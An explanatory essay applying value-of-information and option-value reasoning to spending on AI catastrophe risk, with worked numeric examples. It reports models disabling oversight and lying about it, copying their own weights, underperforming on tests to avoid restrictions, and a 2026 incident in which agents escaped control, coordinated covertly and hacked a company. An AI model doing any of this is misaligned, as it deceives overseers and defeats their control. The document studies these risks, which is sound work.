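# The value of information and the cost of waiting for evidence about AI catastrophe

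## The choice between acting, waiting and paying for evidence

Governments and charitable foundations that want to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer cannot fund everything they would like to. They can spend money on reducing documented harms, which people have already observed and recorded from AI systems, such as fraud, discrimination or loss of privacy. They can spend it on reducing a tail risk, an outcome that looks improbable but would be extremely bad. In debates about AI, the tail risk is usually a catastrophe that advanced systems cause or make possible, with human extinction as the worst case. They can also fund research into how large that tail risk is, which protects nobody by itself but may show where the rest of the money should go. Or they can hold the money back, hoping that experience will settle the question for free.

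Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, treats evidence as something a decision-maker can buy. Gathering it takes time as well as money, and the time matters because harm can happen while the research runs. Economists have applied the same idea to irreversible choices. Both are relevant to AI, where the technology changes quickly and the worst outcome would be permanent.

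### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the policy version of this problem the evidence dilemma. The report, which had more than 100 expert contributors and makes no policy recommendations, applies the term to general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can perform many kinds of task. It says that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do damage, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to harm that they could have prevented.

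The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), gave a stronger warning that if capabilities and their risks increased suddenly, delay could "make mitigation impossible". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes that wording. The difference matters because a society that is merely exposed can still correct its mistake, with some losses, but better evidence is no use once mitigation is impossible.

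Evidence lags behind capability partly for scientific reasons. Developers cannot reliably predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Bengio and colleagues call this second problem the evaluation gap. They cite a study of language models tuned to sound warm. Those models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. In some experiments, they scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions.

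Developers publish only some of the evidence they have about their training data, the safety problems that came up and how their models did on internal tests. Outsiders can seldom repeat the work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they have released.

Commercial incentives discourage developers from delaying a release for more testing. Much of the harm from AI falls on third parties rather than the developer, and a firm that delays may lose customers to a less careful rival. Laws also lag behind the technology, because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while a major law takes years to draft and pass. Some rules, for instance, impose duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also make a model more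 capable by giving it more computing power when it runs, so these thresholds may now target the wrong systems.

Research funding would therefore remove only some of the delay. More studies might narrow the scientific gaps, but getting companies to disclose facts they already hold depends more on law than on funding. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accordingly argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence about risk.

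### Firm evidence and contested evidence

There is firm evidence that scammers use AI tools to clone the voice of an executive or a family member and talk victims into sending money. Bengio and colleagues report cases in which executives authorised transfers of millions, and in one study listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. The total amount of this fraud is uncertain, because most of the evidence comes from incident databases and investigative journalism, and victims often keep quiet out of embarrassment. So even when a harm is well documented, a funder may not know how much of it there is to prevent.

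Experts disagree about the risk of loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some consider human extinction a plausible result. Others answer that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control requires systems that are able to undermine human control, that tend to use that ability, and that people deploy where they have the opportunity. Most of the evidence they found came from laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In at least one experiment, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, to a new server. When models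 did such things, they typically failed in basic ways or researchers detected them, and Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. But Bengio, who chairs their report, stressed in an interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that several concerns had been purely theoretical a year before.

The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include an incident in July 2026, when AI agents, systems that act on computers with little human supervision, escaped OpenAI's control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a technology company. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, independent researchers later found that some 1,200 agents had communicated through secret message boards, where they planned the attack and an attempt to cover it up. Ajeya Cotra, one of those researchers, wrote that the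 incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The incident is evidence from outside the laboratory about ability and opportunity. It is weaker evidence about whether such systems tend to seek lasting control, because the agents were exploiting the site's security gaps in pursuit of a testing goal, according to Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*.

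### Present harms first, or catastrophe first

A dispute over whether AI's present harms or its possible future catastrophes deserve priority became public in March 2023. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has gathered more than 31,000 signatures, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter cited in support *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that paper, objected within days. In a reply on the website of the research institute DAIR (2023), they accused the letter's backers of focusing on hypothetical risks while ignoring the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and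 the concentration of power. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The two sides have not moved closer. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025, with about 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, roughly AI that far surpasses people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. In the autumn of 2026, The Nation made the case for present harms again in *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, which argues that talk of AI escaping control draws attention away from AI that obeys. Its main example is Lavender, a tool that, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli army used in Gaza to draw up lists of people to kill.

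Part of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is, which evidence could in principle narrow, and part is about who bears the burden of proof. The 2025 statement puts the burden on those who want to build superintelligence, so missing evidence counts as a reason to stop. Critics who regard the danger as imaginary treat missing evidence as a reason to spend the money elsewhere. Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about where the burden lies. Some critics do not want to argue about probabilities. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* instead criticises the public debate for treating people who build AI as the natural authorities on its dangers and sidelining other critics.

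The division is less sharp in practice than the slogans suggest. The four critics agreed with the letter's call for watermarks on synthetic media, and both sides wanted companies to answer for the harm their products do. A law requiring developers to disclose what they know would help with both fraud and loss of control. But money and attention are limited, so some choices remain. The 2026 edition of the safety report, for example, leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on emerging risks, where scientific understanding is weakest.

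### Expected value and Bayes' rule

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, a foundation has money for only one of two programmes. An anti-fraud programme is almost certain to prevent 30 units of harm. A safeguard against an AI catastrophe prevents 500 units if the danger is real and nothing otherwise. If the foundation puts the probability of real danger at 10%, the safeguard has an expected value of 0.10 × 500 = 50 units and is the better choice. At 5%, its expected value is 25 units and the anti-fraud programme is better. The two have equal expected value at 6%. If the catastrophe counted for more than 500 units, they would be equal at a lower probability.

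So the choice can depend on a probability that nobody knows well. The Big Technology article dismisses figures such as the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade as guesswork presented as mathematics. That is a fair warning against trusting precise figures, but the foundation still has to choose. If it funds the programme against fraud, it acts as though the probability were below 6%, even if nobody states a number.

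Evidence enters by changing the probability. The prior is the probability that a person gives to a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(danger | positive) = P(positive | danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(positive)

Suppose that the prior probability of danger is 10% and that a research team offers a test for dangerous AI. The test comes out positive 80% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not. In 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100, and the test flags 80 of them. The test also wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. Of the 170 positive results, 80 are correct, so the posterior probability of danger after a positive result is 80 ÷ 170, or about 47%.

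The probability of danger after a positive result is lower than the roughly 80% many people expect. Harmless cases outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces a lot of them. A negative result occurs in 830 cases, of which 20 are dangerous, so the posterior falls to about 2.4%. The foundation would then switch to the programme against fraud, since 2.4% is below the 6% at which its two options are equally good.

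A person's starting point makes a great difference to where the same test leaves them:

| Prior | Posterior after a positive result | Posterior after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

After the same positive result, someone who began at 1% should still think the danger unlikely, while someone who began at 50% should be close to certain. This is one reason an event such as the Hugging Face attack can alarm one informed observer and leave another fairly calm. Observers may also disagree about how often such an event would happen if there were no deeper danger.

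Under the rule, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the prior. The foundation ends at 47% in 17% of cases and at 2.4% in the other 83%, which averages to its prior of 10%. Anyone who commissions an honest test can therefore expect it to change their estimate of the danger, but not to raise or lower it on average.

How far a test result moves the probability depends on the quality of the test, which the evaluation gap can reduce. Suppose dangerous models often recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it catches 30% of real dangers instead of 80%, with the same rate of false alarms. A positive result now raises the probability from 10% to only 25%, and a negative result lowers it to 8%. Both are above the 6% threshold, so the foundation would fund the safeguard whatever the test showed.

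Whether to pay for a test is therefore a different question from whether the danger is real. It depends on three separate issues. The first is what the evidence is worth, given the choices it could change and the cost of obtaining it. The second is whether it can arrive before the harm occurs, while a safeguard would still work. The third is who should pay. Developers hold much of the information but have commercial reasons to withhold it, while governments and foundations could spend the same money on people whom AI is already harming.

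## What a piece of evidence is worth to a decision

Evidence about AI risk helps a government or foundation when it leads to a better choice. The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by seeing the evidence before deciding, not counting the cost of the evidence. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the calculation for statistical samples in 1961, and Ronald Howard's paper "Information Value Theory" (1966) helped make it a standard part of decision analysis.

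### Putting a number on a test

Suppose a government can spend 20 units of money on a safeguard that always prevents an AI catastrophe. If the government doesn't buy it and the danger is real, the catastrophe costs 100 units. The government thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real.

Going without the safeguard has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10 units, while buying it costs 20 for certain. On what it knows now, the government should not buy. It should buy once the probability of danger multiplied by 100 comes to more than 20. The probability at which the two choices cost the same is the action threshold:

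action threshold = cost of the safeguard ÷ loss it prevents = 20 ÷ 100 = 20%

Now imagine research that would reveal for certain whether the danger is real. In the 10% of cases where it is, the government would buy the safeguard and lose 20 instead of 100. In the other 90% it would spend nothing. Its expected loss would fall to 0.10 × 20 = 2:

value of perfect information = expected loss of the best choice now − expected loss when choosing with full knowledge = 10 − 2 = 8

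No real study of this danger can be worth more than 8 to the government, so the government can turn down any study that costs more than that without assessing its quality.

Real tests make mistakes. Take the test that the research team offered the foundation, with its 80% detection rate and 10% rate of false alarms. The government works out its best choice after each possible result, then weights the losses by how often each result occurs:

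value of imperfect information = expected loss of the best choice now − sum over results of (probability of the result × expected loss of the best choice after it)

The government has the same prior as the foundation, so it reaches the same posteriors. After a positive result, which occurs in 17% of cases, the probability is 47%. This is above the threshold, so the government buys the safeguard and loses 20. After a negative result, in the other 83%, the probability is 2.4%, so it does not buy the safeguard and its expected loss is about 2.4. Its overall expected loss with the test is 0.17 × 20 + 0.83 × 2.4, or about 5.4, so the test is worth 10 − 5.4 = 4.6.

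The net value of a study is this figure minus what the study costs. If the test cost 3 units, the government would expect to gain 1.6 by running it, but at a cost of 5 it would expect to lose 0.4. The calculation assumes that the result arrives while the safeguard would still work.

The value of a test depends on the safeguard as much as on the test itself, because finding out about a danger does little good without a good remedy. If the safeguard only halved the chance of catastrophe, it would prevent 50 units of loss on average when the danger is real, and the action threshold would double to 40%. A positive result would put the probability of danger at 47%, barely above the threshold, and the same test would be worth 0.6 units.

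### Evidence that changes no decision

A weaker test comes out positive in 50% of cases where the danger is real and in 40% of cases where it is not. A positive result raises the government's probability from 10% to 12%, and a negative result lowers it to 8.5%. Both are below 20%, so the government does the same thing either way and the test is worth nothing to it. The test is still somewhat informative, because either result moves the government's estimate a little. But if the government bought the safeguard after every positive result, it would buy 41% of the time, usually when there was no danger, and its expected loss would rise from 10 to 13.2.

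Evidence therefore has value only if at least one possible result would change what the decision-maker does. How often that happens depends on how far the decision-maker starts from the threshold. With the same safeguard, people with different priors would put these values on the evidence:

| Prior | Best choice without evidence | Perfect information | Test with 80% detection, 10% false alarms | Test with 50% detection, 40% false alarms |
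|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Do not buy | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | Do not buy | 8 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 20% | Either | 16 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| 50% | Buy | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | Buy | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The better test is worth something to anyone whose prior is between about 3% and 53%, and the weaker one only to people between about 17% and 23%. People who think an AI catastrophe is almost impossible and people who think it is almost certain can agree that a study is well designed and still decline to pay for it.

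The person at 90% may still have a strong reason to pay for the better test if someone else, such as a government at 10%, decides whether to buy the safeguard. Without the test, the government will not buy, and the worried person expects a loss of 90. With it, the government buys after a positive result, which the worried person expects 73% of the time. This lowers the worried person's expected loss to 32.6, so the test is worth 57.4 to them. People who are already convinced of a danger can thus gain more from evidence than anyone else, provided that it reaches undecided people who have the power to act.

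People below the threshold also need a test that seldom raises false alarms, while people above it need one that seldom misses a danger. Suppose a third test detects 95% of real dangers but gives false alarms half the time. It is worth nothing to the government at 10%, because a positive result raises the probability to only 17%, still below the threshold. It is worth 3 to someone at 50%, three times as much as the test with 80% detection. That person already plans to buy the safeguard and would give it up only after a reassuring result they could trust, which this test can provide because it rarely misses a danger.

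David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one test is better than another for every decision-maker, whatever their prior and whatever is at stake, exactly when someone could imitate the second test by scrambling the results of the first. The 80% test is better than the 50% test in this sense, because anyone could imitate the 50% test by running the 80% test and reporting a positive for a random 53% of its positive results and 39% of its negative results. Neither the 80% test nor the 95% test can be imitated by scrambling the other's results, so neither is better for everyone.

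### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

None of the values in the table is negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds for any decision-maker who maximises expected utility, which is the average of how much they value each possible result, weighted by its probability. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

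The government's choice shows how the proof works. Splitting the expected loss of each option according to the test result gives:

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not buy | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Buy | 3.4 | 16.6 | 20 |

Without the test, the government has to choose a whole row, and the better row totals 10. With the test, it can choose the smaller figure in each column, 3.4 and 2, which add up to 5.4. In any such table, the smallest figures from each column add up to no more than the smallest row total. If the same row is better in every column, the two sums are equal and the test is worth nothing.

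Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, writes this in terms of utility. A is an act, K is a state of the world, e is a result of the experiment, and U(A, K) is the utility of doing A when K is the case:

deciding now = max over A of [sum over e and K of P(K) × P(e | K) × U(A, K)]

deciding after the experiment = sum over e of [max over A of the sum over K of P(K) × P(e | K) × U(A, K)]

The formulas differ only in the order of two steps. If we decide now, we add up over the results and then pick one act for all of them, whereas if we decide after the experiment, we pick the best act for each result and then add up.

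Skyrms spells out several premises that the proof needs. The experiment has to cost nothing, and running it must not change the state of the world or the acts available afterwards. Skyrms illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, whose job is to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry. Some AI tests break the premise more seriously. OpenAI's test of its agents in July 2026 led to the attack on Hugging Face. A study also breaks the premise if it lasts until a safeguard would no longer work, because that removes one of the available acts.

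The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker expects to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. A government that knows it will overreact to the 50% test, and buy the safeguard after every positive result, does better not to run it. An organisation that expects to explain away bad news does better not to pay for the evidence. Skyrms reports a proof by Paul Graves that the theorem still holds when an observation only makes a claim more or less probable, as most findings about AI do. People must still regard the coming change in their beliefs as genuine learning, so that their posteriors average out to their prior.

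Finally, the theorem depends on which decision theory the person follows. Good used Leonard Savage's, in which the probabilities of the states of the world do not depend on the act. The theorem fails under evidential decision theory, which treats a person's choice as evidence about the state of the world. Skyrms shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A good predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the player would also take a visible $1,000. An evidential decision theorist would refuse a free look inside, because the player would then take both boxes whatever the look revealed, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty. The case matters little for the safeguard, since buying the safeguard is hardly evidence that AI is dangerous.

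Philosophers disagree about how damaging such cases are. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false". Wheeler sets out a common Bayesian reply, that apparent exceptions contain a hidden cost of learning. That reply works well for the match and the lost time, because the experiment destroys something of value and the decision-maker can subtract the loss.

### When other people react

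A test's hidden harm is harder to predict when it comes from how other people react to the result. Suppose the government publishes a negative result from its 80% test and AI companies, relieved, take fewer precautions. If this raised the probability of danger from 2.4% to 8%, the expected loss after a negative result would rise from 2.4 to 8, and the test would lose all its value.

Blackwell's result concerns one decision-maker in an uncertain world that does not react, but it extends to some contests. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that more information cannot hurt a player when one side's gain is always the other's loss. It also notes that in other games more information can help or hurt, because all the players may change their behaviour. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example with an AI system that can see whether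 a defender is strong or weak and can reveal it publicly. The system will reveal that a defender is strong, since the attacker then stays away. If it stays silent, the attacker can infer that the defender is probably weak, so the defender can end up worse off on average than if the system had known nothing.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build advanced AI in which a disaster hurts everyone and more information can make one more likely. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI avoids disaster equals the winning team's safety level. For two teams that have random capabilities between 0 and 2 and regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster, the paper's formulas give a probability of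 disaster of zero if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut precautions, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

The finding that publishing capabilities makes a race more dangerous depends on the strongest team being certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck also affects who wins. Publishing capabilities still leads closely matched states to cut safety drastically, but states that learn they are far apart compete less. Unless small leads nearly guarantee victory, this second effect is larger, and public information is safer than private information. Whether to publish estimates of rivals' capabilities therefore depends on how much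 luck affects the race, which nobody has measured for AI.

In a race, evidence about the danger itself may not change developers' decisions. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner takes nearly all the gains while everyone suffers equally from a catastrophe, so the harm cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy. A study showing that the catastrophe would be worse than people thought has no value to these players, because it wouldn't change what they do. It could be valuable to a government able to make developers liable for the harm, since liability raises the cost of unsafe deployment for the developer responsible.

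### When failure is permanent

Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, makes the more sweeping claim that when failure is permanent, more precise information makes collapse more likely over any finite period. In his model, players act repeatedly in a situation whose true state they cannot see. They share a public signal and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. After a failure, nobody earns anything again. At a certain level of belief, the players switch from safe behaviour to behaviour that may cause the failure, as investors do when they refuse to renew a loan to a shaky borrower. Before play begins, they can choose to add noise to the signal.

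Precise signals spread beliefs out more widely, so they are more likely to push players past the point where they change what they do. In the safeguard example, suppose that a rival state would attack AI data centres, causing 50 units of damage, if it came to think that the probability of danger was above 40%. The 80% test raises the probability to 47% in 17% of cases, so publishing its results brings an expected 8.5 units of damage, more than the 4.6 units the test is worth. A noisier version with 20% false alarms raises the probability to only 31%, which is enough for the government to buy the safeguard but too little to provoke the attack. This version is worth 2.8 units.

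The mechanism is possible, but Kirk's proofs do not establish his general claim. They require that spreading beliefs out near the switching point lowers the average chance of survival, whichever side of the point the players start on. But if they start on the dangerous side, precise news can only help, because it may bring them back to safe behaviour. The slopes Kirk assumes in his appendix describe a curve for which spreading beliefs out around the switching point raises that average.

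Kirk's main example has a more basic problem. Two players choose each period whether to continue or withdraw, and if either withdraws, the game ends and both get nothing. Continuing yields a positive amount in one state of the world and zero in the other, so neither player ever gains by withdrawing. If both always continue, neither has a reason to change, however precise the signals, and collapse never occurs. Yet Kirk uses this game to prove that no such stable outcome exists when signals are precise. He also calculates the limit of the probability of collapse as 1, when it is 0.

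His other example is a colonial power deciding how much to extract from a colony that might revolt. The colony does not act strategically, so there is only one decision-maker and Good's argument applies. A ruler who could ignore the extra precision cannot expect a lower payoff from having it. Precision could still lower the chance of survival if the ruler used it to take profitable risks, and Kirk mostly judges outcomes by survival. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) likewise objects to ranking information by ordinary expected utility when failure is permanent. That objection changes the standard for judging decisions but does not refute Good's theorem.

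AI policy meets only some of Kirk's conditions. Human extinction would be permanent, like the failure in his model. But in his model pessimism causes the collapse, whereas an AI catastrophe would come from the AI system, and alarming evidence about a system usually makes people more careful with it. Kirk also assumes that everyone shares the same signal and that nobody can privately learn more. AI developers hold a great deal of private evidence, so adding noise to the public signal would deprive governments of information that developers would still have.

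*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that a lack of concrete evidence may lead states to underestimate the risk of rogue AI but also make a preventive war less likely. If so, a government with alarming evidence has to consider which rivals will see it and how they may respond.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Many arguments for research on AI catastrophe rest on a small probability multiplied by a very large loss. Suppose that the probability of danger is one in a thousand and the safeguard still costs 20. The value of evidence then depends heavily on the loss that the government assumes:

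| Loss from catastrophe | Action threshold | Best choice without evidence | Perfect information | Test with 80% detection, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | Do not buy | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2% | Do not buy | 0.98 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Do not buy | 9.98 | 6.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | Buy | 19.98 | 0 |

If the government would not buy the safeguard without further evidence, the value of perfect information grows almost in proportion to the loss. A tenfold uncertainty in the loss therefore means about a tenfold uncertainty in the value of the research. Once the loss passes 20,000, the government would buy the safeguard anyway, so perfect information can only save it the 20 units when there is no danger. The imperfect test becomes worthless again at a loss of 100,000, because even a negative result leaves the probability of danger slightly above the threshold for buying the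 safeguard.

The value of research that shows which safeguard works has no such ceiling. Suppose the government can afford one of two safeguards, only one of which would work, and doesn't know which. Finding out is worth 50 units if the loss is 100,000 and 500 if it is 1,000,000. The case for this kind of research therefore depends on the assumed loss, however large that loss is.

There is no agreed figure for the loss from a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the formula for expected loss assigns no value to humanity's future, and that assigning one requires explicit choices about consequences and values. In *Value of GCR Information*, a study of global catastrophic risks (GCRs), Barrett (2017) found published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe ranging from $10 billion to infinity. If the loss is infinite, the action threshold is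 zero, so the government should buy the safeguard at any price, and no test that left some probability of danger could change that decision.

In one calculation in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner acting for society would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove a long-run extinction risk from AI that "would seem to be almost negligible". The share is larger when AI brings faster growth and when the planner gives more weight to the future. People who agree on the probability of catastrophe can therefore disagree about what research is worth because they weigh future people differently.

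Barrett compares safeguards by how much they reduce the yearly probability of catastrophe per dollar, to try to avoid putting a price on catastrophe itself. He then asks how much a funder should pay to learn which safeguard does best. His example covers asteroids, comets and nuclear war, and compares a $7.5 billion system for tracking and deflecting asteroids with a year's food for everyone on Earth, which would cost $1.8 trillion and help after any of the three. Perfect information is worth $2 billion if the analysis includes nuclear war and $400 million if it does not. Both figures are upper limits on what to spend on research, since no real study removes all uncertainty.

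The method ranks ways to reduce the risk but cannot show whether the best of them is worth its cost, because that depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. Barrett acknowledges that his formula can also give a positive value to research that leaves the best option unchanged. Under the standard definition that research is worth nothing, so his figures may be too high. He could use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often large objects hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so the probabilities in a similar calculation for AI would rest mostly on judgement.

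## Learning before an irreversible choice, and quasi-option value

In the examples so far, the government saw its test result before it had to decide. More often, a decision-maker has to act now and expects better evidence later. The usefulness of that evidence then depends on how much room today's choice leaves for acting on it. A government that holds back an AI system can still release it next year, while one that allows the release may be unable to take the system back. But a government that delays building a safeguard may have too little time left to build it next year.

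### Learn then act, act then learn, and hedging

The economists Alan Manne and Richard Richels worked out terms for this problem when they studied greenhouse gas policy. Under "learn then act", the uncertainty clears up before anyone has to decide, so the policy can fit the facts. Under "act then learn", policymakers have to choose a policy for the coming decades first and can revise it once they know more. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (Ha-Duong, 1998) describes how Manne and Richels applied this in 1992. They assumed a 60% chance that the world would need no limit on carbon dioxide emissions, and chances of 24% and 16% for two different cuts below the 1990 level. They then calculated the value of perfect information about the right limit as the difference between the expected total costs of the best policy under each order of events.

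A planner who has to act before learning will often hedge by taking a partial measure now and revising it later. Manne and Richels (1995), in *The Greenhouse Debate*, describe a sensible hedge as one that "balances the risks of waiting against those of premature action".

Suppose that the government with a 10% probability of danger and a possible loss of 100 will find out next year whether the danger is real, and that no catastrophe can happen before then. The safeguard costs 20 if work starts this year. If the government does nothing this year, putting the safeguard in place next year will take a crash programme costing 60. But if it spends 3 now on preparation, such as training inspectors and drafting rules, the safeguard will still cost only 20 next year.

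| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Build the safeguard now | 20 |
| Do nothing now, then build in a hurry if the danger is real | 0.10 × 60 = 6 |
| Prepare now, then build if the danger is real | 3 + 0.10 × 20 = 5 |
| Learn today, then act | 0.10 × 20 = 2 |

Preparation is the government's best policy. Learning the truth today instead of next year would save it another 3. Perfect information was worth 8 in the earlier version of the example, where the government would never learn the truth for free.

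Preparation is also the cheapest policy for anyone who puts the probability of danger between 7.5% and 85%. Without the prospect of learning, a government would need a probability above 20% to justify the safeguard. People who disagree widely about the probability of danger could therefore agree to prepare, provided they also agree that they will learn in time whether the danger is real.

In the 1990s, climate economists disagreed about how big a hedge should be. In *Hedging and tolerable windows*, Yohe reports that a working group of modellers generally found that hedging against even very costly but unlikely events added only a small premium to the best carbon tax. In another paper, he found that modest early emissions cuts were enough if all the uncertainty was resolved by 2020, which did not happen. But he also found that hedging seemed to justify unusually severe early cuts if governments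 had to keep both the speed and the amount of warming within narrow limits. A hedge can stay small when the planner expects an early answer and can adjust cheaply afterwards.

Economists use the labels "act then learn" and "learn then act" differently. For Manne and Richels, "act then learn" covers any first move, including doing nothing. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, use it for taking strong measures early, and "learn then act" for putting them off.

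### Quasi-option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, studied irreversible choices. The usual example is a dam that would flood a beautiful valley. A society can put off building the dam, but it cannot get the valley back after flooding it. If people will learn more about what the valley is worth, a cost-benefit analysis that uses only today's average estimates is biased towards building. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally involve some restriction of the irreversible activity, even for someone who is not averse to risk and cares only about the average outcome.

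They called the missing item quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open that comes from being able to use information learned later. The name distinguishes it from an older idea, option value, which, unlike quasi-option value, depends on attitudes to risk. Option value can also be negative.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow the release of an AI system that nobody could withdraw afterwards. Release yields a benefit of 10 at once. In the next period it yields 40 if the system is safe, which has a probability of 80%, and a loss of 100 if it is not. If the government waits, it gains nothing in the first period and can then either release the system for the later gain or loss, or never release it. The government has three values to work out:

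release now = 10 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 22

wait without learning = larger of (0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100) and 0 = 12

wait with learning = 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 0 = 32

If the government will know by the second period whether the system is safe, it can wait and release the system only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 32. An analyst who ignores learning values waiting at only 12 and releasing now at 22, and concludes that releasing now is better by 10. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of waiting, 32 − 12 = 20. It exceeds the apparent gain of 10 from releasing now, so waiting is better.

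Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. B is the benefit in the second period, d is the decision to release or not, and θ is the fact that nobody yet knows, such as whether the system is safe:

quasi-option value = E[max over d of B(d, θ)] − max over d of E[B(d, θ)]

E is the average over the possible values of θ. The government decides after learning θ in the first term and before learning it in the second. The difference is never negative, as with any free evidence for a single decision-maker.

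Michael Hanemann showed in 1989 that this is a conditional value of information. The evidence is worth 20 units to a government that has held the system back, but nothing to one that has already released it, because that government has no decision left for the evidence to improve.

### The other option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related idea for business investment. The Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry *Option value* explains their best-known example. A firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%. Building now has an expected profit of $600 in today's money. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it gives up one sale, but its expected profit increases to $773. The Dixit–Pindyck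 option value is the $173 the firm gains by being able to wait.

For the AI system, this option value is 32 − 22 = 10, half the quasi-option value. The two differ because this one compares waiting and learning with the best the government could do if it had to decide now, while quasi-option value compares it with waiting without learning.

Fisher argued that the two definitions of option value are equivalent. He put the release problem into Dixit and Pindyck's form and subtracted one expression from another, so that the first-period terms cancelled. But those terms cancel only if waiting would be the better choice even without learning. In the release example it would not be, because releasing now is worth 22 and waiting without learning is worth 12. Fisher's two expressions come to 32 and 22 rather than 32 and 12, so the option value is 10 by one definition and 20 by the other.

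The figure of 10 is also the value of information in the whole decision, because it is the difference between the best the government can do with the evidence and the best it can do without it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguished the value of information from quasi-option value. He added that some of his conclusions change when development can be partial instead of all or nothing, as it can when a company releases a system in stages.

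People in debates about AI sometimes argue for a policy because it preserves option value. A positive quasi-option value does not by itself show that waiting is right, since the immediate benefit of acting may be larger. A positive Dixit–Pindyck value does show that waiting is better, because the calculation has already subtracted what the government gives up by waiting.

### When releasing now is better

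Small changes to the example can reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Release now | Wait with learning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 32 | Wait |
| Immediate benefit is 25, not 10 | 37 | 32 | Release |
| System is 95% likely to be safe, not 80% | 43 | 38 | Release |
| Evidence is a test with 80% detection and 10% false alarms | 22 | 24.8 | Wait |
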